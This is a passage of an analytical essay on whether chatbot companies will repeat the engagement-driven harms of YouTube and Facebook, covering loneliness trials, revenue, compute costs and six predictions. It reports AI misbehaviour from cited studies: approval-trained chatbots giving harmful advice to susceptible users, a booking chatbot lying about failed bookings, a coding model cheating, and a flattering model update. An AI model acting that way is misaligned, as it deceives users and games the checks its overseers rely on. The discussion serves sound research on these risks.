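*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a causal answer because it randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to have AI assistants blocked for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. The longer block had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

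Participants used ChatGPT mostly for work and practical questions, so companionship is an unlikely explanation. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked the chatbot. An assistant could therefore make people slightly lonelier just by being useful, even if its developer never optimized it for engagement.

The result also casts some doubt on a causal explanation of the OpenAI–MIT correlation between use and loneliness. If more use caused more loneliness, heavy users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between daily use and benefit. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more. The effect is modest, and the participants knew they had given up AI, a problem Meta also raised about Project Mercury.

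Trials that give people a chatbot have produced less evidence of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for 21 days. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work by De Freitas and others in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness because people felt heard.

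### Is the objective at fault, or the safeguards?

The therapy experiment is the best evidence on this question because the same chatbot, with approval as its only objective, behaved well toward most users and badly toward a few. It gave good advice to people who approved of good advice, so the objective was harmful only where the chatbot could win approval by harming the user. The choice of signal matters for the same reason. Cursor rewards code that programmers keep, and that reward is harder to earn by flattering them.

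Safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. When they mixed ordinary safety training data into each round, making up as much as 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior hardly fell. The model scored better on standard safety tests, so the safeguard mainly made the problem harder to detect.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced bad behavior but sometimes replaced one kind with another. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the blatant examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones it missed.

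Mixing rewards has a similar limit, because a model can still learn the easiest way to earn a flawed reward when that reward is given less weight. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the lower weight on hearts avoided most of the loss of helpfulness, but the increase in how often the chatbot said "bye" was still about 60% as large as at the higher weight.

Longer-term feedback looks more promising, provided that it comes from asking people what they think. In the month-long British trial, a developer who used ratings from the twentieth session would have had much less reason to choose a warm chatbot than one who used ratings from the first. Return visits might still have favored the warm versions, since people grew more attached to them even as they found them less engaging. The trial required everyone to keep chatting, so it couldn't test whether they would have come back by choice.

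These experiments suggest that the objective deserves more of the blame, but the safeguards they tested were weak. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a better judge would probably notice a chatbot inventing reasons not to travel just after a booking fails. It would have more trouble detecting the lower satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured over three weeks, because a filter that reads one conversation at a time has no other conversations to compare it with.

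## Where does the comparison hold, where does it fail, and what does it predict?

Training on approval can lead a language model to flatter people, but a company needs a reason to keep training it that way. YouTube and Facebook made their money from advertising, could show another video or post at very little cost, and ranked material that other people had made. Chatbot companies differ from them on all three points.

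### Who pays, and for what

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from business customers, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). The company had not expected businesses to provide half of its revenue until the end of the year, but coding agents helped them get there early. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). DeepLearning.AI reported $20 billion for that year, which was probably an annualized rate.

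Advertising is still a small part of the business. ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, 2026, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*). Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, puts OpenAI's total revenue at about $50 billion a year through November, so ads made up about 6% of it even during a seasonal spike. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and its filing for a stock market listing never mentions advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

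These figures support the view that chatbot companies have better incentives than Facebook had, because a business that buys an AI coder pays for working code and gains nothing from a long chat. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes Anthropic as a company that builds software to replace old workflows and has no advertising network. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each spent more than $10 million over twelve months. Even at the Cyber Monday rate, ads bring in about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so one of those Anthropic customers brings in as much revenue as ads shown to four million ChatGPT users.

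But a company can serve both groups and treat them differently. Most ChatGPT users are on the free tier, and advertising is the only way to earn money from those who will never subscribe. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Zoë Hitzig's warning about ads applies mainly to this ad-supported part of the business.

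Companies that sell AI to businesses also have an interest in retention. Anthropic tells investors that its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning existing customers spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers pay by usage, so a model that takes more steps to finish a job can earn its maker more. Competition seems to limit this for now, since Anthropic advertises that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

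On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main goal was now "time-discounted revenue" and no longer the number of users. Discounting means counting a dollar due later as less than a dollar today. For a subscriber who pays monthly, with r the chance of renewing each month and d the present value of a dollar due next month:

discounted revenue = monthly price / (1 − r × d)

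A hypothetical subscriber who pays $20 a month is worth $336 if the monthly renewal rate r is 0.95 and the monthly discount factor d is 0.99. Raising r to 0.96 increases that by 20%, to $403. If d is only 0.8, the same improvement adds about 3%. Whether Brockman's goal gives OpenAI much reason to keep people coming back therefore depends heavily on d. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the goal as short-term revenue, which would suggest a low d, but a company preparing to sell shares also has to persuade investors that its customers will stay.

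### What a reply costs

OpenAI has said that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. Less use also lowers its costs, because every reply uses computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. That is about 48 cents per dollar of revenue, though the figure may include training as well as answering customers. Two quarters earlier, compute cost more than the company's revenue.

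For free users the margin is thin. Someone who gets ten replies a week gets 520 a year, so $2.50 in ads comes to about half a cent per reply. If a reply costs more than that, OpenAI loses money on this person. (The true figure is higher for people who see ads.)

High costs discourage long chats but not frequent ones. Suppose that a company earns 2 cents in ads per visit, however long the visit lasts, and that each reply costs 0.3 cents:

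| One user's week | Visits | Replies per visit | Ad income | Cost of replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 4 | 10¢ | 6¢ | 4¢ |
| Longer chats | 5 | 8 | 10¢ | 12¢ | −2¢ |
| More visits | 10 | 4 | 20¢ | 12¢ | 8¢ |

The user gets 40 replies in both of the last two rows, but the company loses money in one and doubles its profit in the other. So while replies remain expensive, there is good reason to expect that no chatbot company will copy YouTube's 2012 objective, but the expense doesn't give us reason to expect a company to stop optimizing for return visits, which OpenAI still measures.

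The cost argument could also weaken. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. Its commitments now total about $895 billion. Once a company has paid for a machine, an extra reply on it costs little, so a company with idle machines has a reason to encourage use. In late 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter renting more at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts, which was a main cause of its operating loss. If demand ever falls short of the capacity it has ordered, its incentives will look more like Facebook's.

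### Work that users can check

Cursor is largely right that programmers quickly expose cheating by its coding model, Composer. A feed has no equivalent of a program that fails to run, and YouTube viewers don't report a wasted evening as a fault.

Advice and comfort are harder to check, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can prefer a flattering chatbot without finding its advice more useful. Someone whose chatbot wrongly supports them in a quarrel may never find out, because they don't make the apology that would have ended it.

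Payment doesn't reliably separate safe uses from risky ones, since a person can pay monthly for a companion and a student can use a free account to check algebra. Office workers also ask for things that are hard to verify. A manager who wants an opinion on a business plan may prefer an assistant that praises it, and the employer who pays the bill will not see the conversation. Still, the money does seem to be concentrated where answers are easiest to check. Rijo reports that users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code average under $75 a month.

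Even code is only partly checkable, and Cursor's own engineers caught Composer cheating. As agents take on longer jobs, customers will have to review more work for each result, and some will look only at the result.

### Choosing posts and writing replies

Facebook's ranking formula did some of its damage by changing what publishers and political parties posted. A chatbot writes its own replies, so this mechanism is mostly absent.

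A chatbot is also easier to repair than a recommender. OpenAI began withdrawing HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, within days. Facebook could change its ranking weights just as fast, but it could not undo what publishers had already learned from the old ones.

Unlike a feed, which can show only what somebody has posted, a chatbot can write something new for a single user. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on approval gave bad advice only to the few simulated users who rewarded it. Facebook's ranking could have selected posts to suit such users, but only if somebody had already written them.

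Chatbots are also starting to attract outside producers. Users write the characters on Meta's apps, and OpenAI is testing agents that advertisers sponsor. Once businesses earn money from a chatbot's recommendations, they will have a reason to tailor their websites and product descriptions to it, much as publishers did for Facebook.

The law may also treat chatbots and recommenders differently. A company has a weaker claim to Section 230's protection for text its own model wrote than for its users' posts, so chatbot makers may face lawsuits sooner than Meta did.

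### Published rules and a known precedent

OpenAI's published Model Spec rules out optimizing replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Researchers can test a model against a published rule, and employees can quote it in an argument. Outsiders learned the point values in Facebook's formula only through a leak. AI developers also know the Facebook story well, and some of them, such as OpenAI's Fidji Simo, worked there.

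Knowing about an earlier mistake only partly protects a company, however, because YouTube and Facebook both chose the objectives that later caused trouble while correcting earlier mistakes. YouTube adopted watch time to get rid of deceptive thumbnails, and Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions (MSI) partly to reduce passive viewing. Each company fixed the fault it had noticed but chose another proxy. OpenAI has now disclaimed time spent as a goal, the best-known fault of the older platforms, but it still tracks how often people return.

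According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's legal structure requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. A trust run by people with no financial stake will have the power to elect a majority of the board, while the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

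Outside shareholders will find it hard to force Anthropic to chase engagement, but they could not force Zuckerberg either, and he still protected the Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric. Founders who control a company can give up revenue, but they may not want to. Anthropic also has a duty to balance interests, which Meta lacked, though the people who do the balancing have wide discretion.

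### Could flattery spread to other tasks?

Facebook's weight on comments affected only the feed. A language model uses the same network to discuss a breakup, a tax return and a bug in a program, so training it to please people in one kind of conversation might change how it handles the others. Safety researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere. If flattery spreads this way, chatbots could be worse than recommenders, because an objective meant for casual chat would also damage the work that businesses pay for.

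Some of the evidence suggests this. Meta's chatbot became less helpful after training on heart reactions, and the company's AI characters got worse at programming as the team made them more engaging. One of El and Zou's models wrote less truthful sales pitches, though the pitches hardly sold better.

These are mostly losses of ability, though, and a model can get worse at programming without becoming dishonest about it. The experiment by Williams and colleagues also counts against the idea, because their chatbot gave bad advice to a few users but not to the rest. The narrow version may be harder to notice, because the broad version would give paying customers a reason to complain. A direct test would train a model to win approval in casual conversation, then check whether it became more likely to approve faulty code.

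### Six predictions

If the commercial pressures on chatbot makers resemble those on YouTube and Facebook, the history of those platforms suggests what should happen next:

| Prediction | What would count against it | Chatbots so far |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly measured quantities win launch decisions | Companies often reject versions that did well in short A/B tests | Borne out, in a few cases |
| Companies present changes as benefits to users | A company tells users that a change is mainly for its own revenue | Borne out |
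| Staff see harms before the public does | Users or outsiders notice the main harms first | Borne out for flattery, contradicted for mental health crises |
| Companies adopt only part of a fix that costs use | A company adopts such a fix in full and keeps it | Borne out once, weakly |
| Large corrections follow exposure or liability | A company makes a large, costly correction without outside pressure | Borne out for exposure, untested for liability |
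| No company gives up engagement far beyond its rivals | A company gives up use that its rivals profit from, at a real cost | Untested |

The evidence on launch decisions is good but comes from few companies. Most of it concerns OpenAI's release of HH and Meta's week-long tests of its characters. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a launch. If OpenAI published a case in which it gave up a gain in daily use for that reason, the prediction would look much weaker.

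Companies do describe changes as good for users, but this is not very informative, because a company that had truly improved its product would use the same language. OpenAI announced its first billion dollars a year in advertising as a milestone in "expanding access to AI", and ads do help pay for free accounts. Meta's engineers were also quite open about wanting engagement when they wrote for other engineers, as Zuckerberg was about advertising when he spoke to investors in 2018.

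Employees at OpenAI discussed HH's flattery before anyone outside could see it. But OpenAI was not looking for signs of distress, and early warnings of the mental health crises came from users. Chatbots differ from the precedent because users can see some of the faults themselves. Anyone can take a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea, whereas nobody scrolling through Facebook could have seen how a weight of 30 was affecting political parties across Europe. The public should therefore catch obvious faults in chatbots faster than it caught those in feeds, but it won't have the same advantage with harms that build up slowly.

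The case for partial fixes rests on GPT-5. OpenAI made it less validating for everyone, going further than Facebook did with most of its researchers' proposals. Two months later, OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. That looks like a partial retreat, but it could also be a sensible way to serve people who want a warm model that doesn't encourage delusions. No public document shows that OpenAI weakened a safety measure to win back users.

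OpenAI withdrew HH because of public complaints, which fits the prediction about exposure. Confirming the prediction about liability would require a chatbot equivalent of Meta's settlement, under which a court can enforce product changes. OpenAI promised better support for people in crisis after Adam Raine's parents sued, but a promise demands less of a company than the ten years of audited obligations in Meta's settlement.

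Anthropic's refusal of advertising is only weak evidence against the prediction about restraint, because it costs the company little. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told MediaPost that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", so the company has few free users to show ads to. In a proper test, a company with a large consumer business would give up some of it while its competitors kept theirs.

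All six predictions were written in late 2026 with knowledge of HH, so their agreement with it counts for less. They will be more credible if they also hold for the next few years of releases.

### The rival prediction

People who think paid work will shape AI expect its objectives to move toward task success. OpenAI's recent behavior fits that expectation well. In October 2025 the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By December 2026 Brockman was telling staff that prioritizing revenue meant they would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay" before bringing a capability to everyone. He also said the free and cheap plans would stay.

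His memo changed a business goal. There is no public evidence of a matching change in how OpenAI trains ChatGPT or decides what to launch, and at YouTube and Facebook, business goals, training and launch decisions did not always change together. Still, if businesses supply most of the revenue and leave when the work is bad, the people who choose training signals have a strong reason to reward good work.

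The two predictions agree about coding agents, where a company that wants customers to return also wants the code to run. They disagree about the free chatbot. If the needs of paying businesses set the objective for the whole company, the free version should become less flattering along with the paid one, since it would be odd to spend money on separate training for people who pay nothing. If the recommender precedent holds, the free version should drift toward whatever brings people back, while the business version stays blunt. Running the same flattery tests on a company's free chatbot and its business product at every major release would help distinguish the two predictions. A widening gap would favor the precedent, and low flattery in both would favor the view that paying businesses set the objective.

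A gap between the consumer and business products would need careful interpretation. Consumers ask for comfort more often than businesses do, so the tests would have to ask both products the same questions. A company might also make its free chatbot warmer because people are better off with it. Kirk and colleagues found that models became warmer between 2023 and 2025. This trend slightly favors the precedent, but it ended before OpenAI's business revenue passed its consumer revenue, and it doesn't measure the gap between the products.

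### Do designers control the goal?

The main objection to the comparison is that designers control the goals of AI systems in a way that nobody controls the goals of companies. Facebook is a good counterexample to the idea that this control is enough to prevent commercial drift. Its engineers controlled the feed more exactly than any developer controls a chatbot. They could change the points for any interaction, and often did. But the company rejected changes that lowered MSI too much, so the engineers had little freedom to choose what the formula was for.

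The precedent refutes the claim that designers' control makes commercial drift impossible, since one clear case is enough to refute a general rule. It can't show that drift is likely. Suppose we want to know whether 90% or 30% of companies with engagement objectives end up with harms like Facebook's. If we picked two companies at random, both would be nine times as likely to have gone badly at the 90% rate (0.9² = 0.81) as at the 30% rate (0.3² = 0.09). But people cite YouTube and Facebook because they went badly and because leaks and lawsuits left a record. Anyone looking for two bad examples would have found them at either rate, so these two cases are almost no evidence about which rate is right.

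The two cases aren't independent either. Both companies sold advertising in the same decade and competed for the same hours of people's time. Adding TikTok or Snap would enlarge the sample without making it much more varied. Companies with better records, such as Netflix, or Google when it cut its search ads, get less attention. Even the claim that the two cases "went badly" needs some care, because there is much stronger evidence that these objectives changed what people saw than that they made people unhappy.

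The designers' side is also right that developers can test a chatbot for flattery before release and replace a bad version in days. Whether they do so in time depends on what else the company is measuring. OpenAI could have held back HH when its staff objected, but it released HH and withdrew it only after users objected too.
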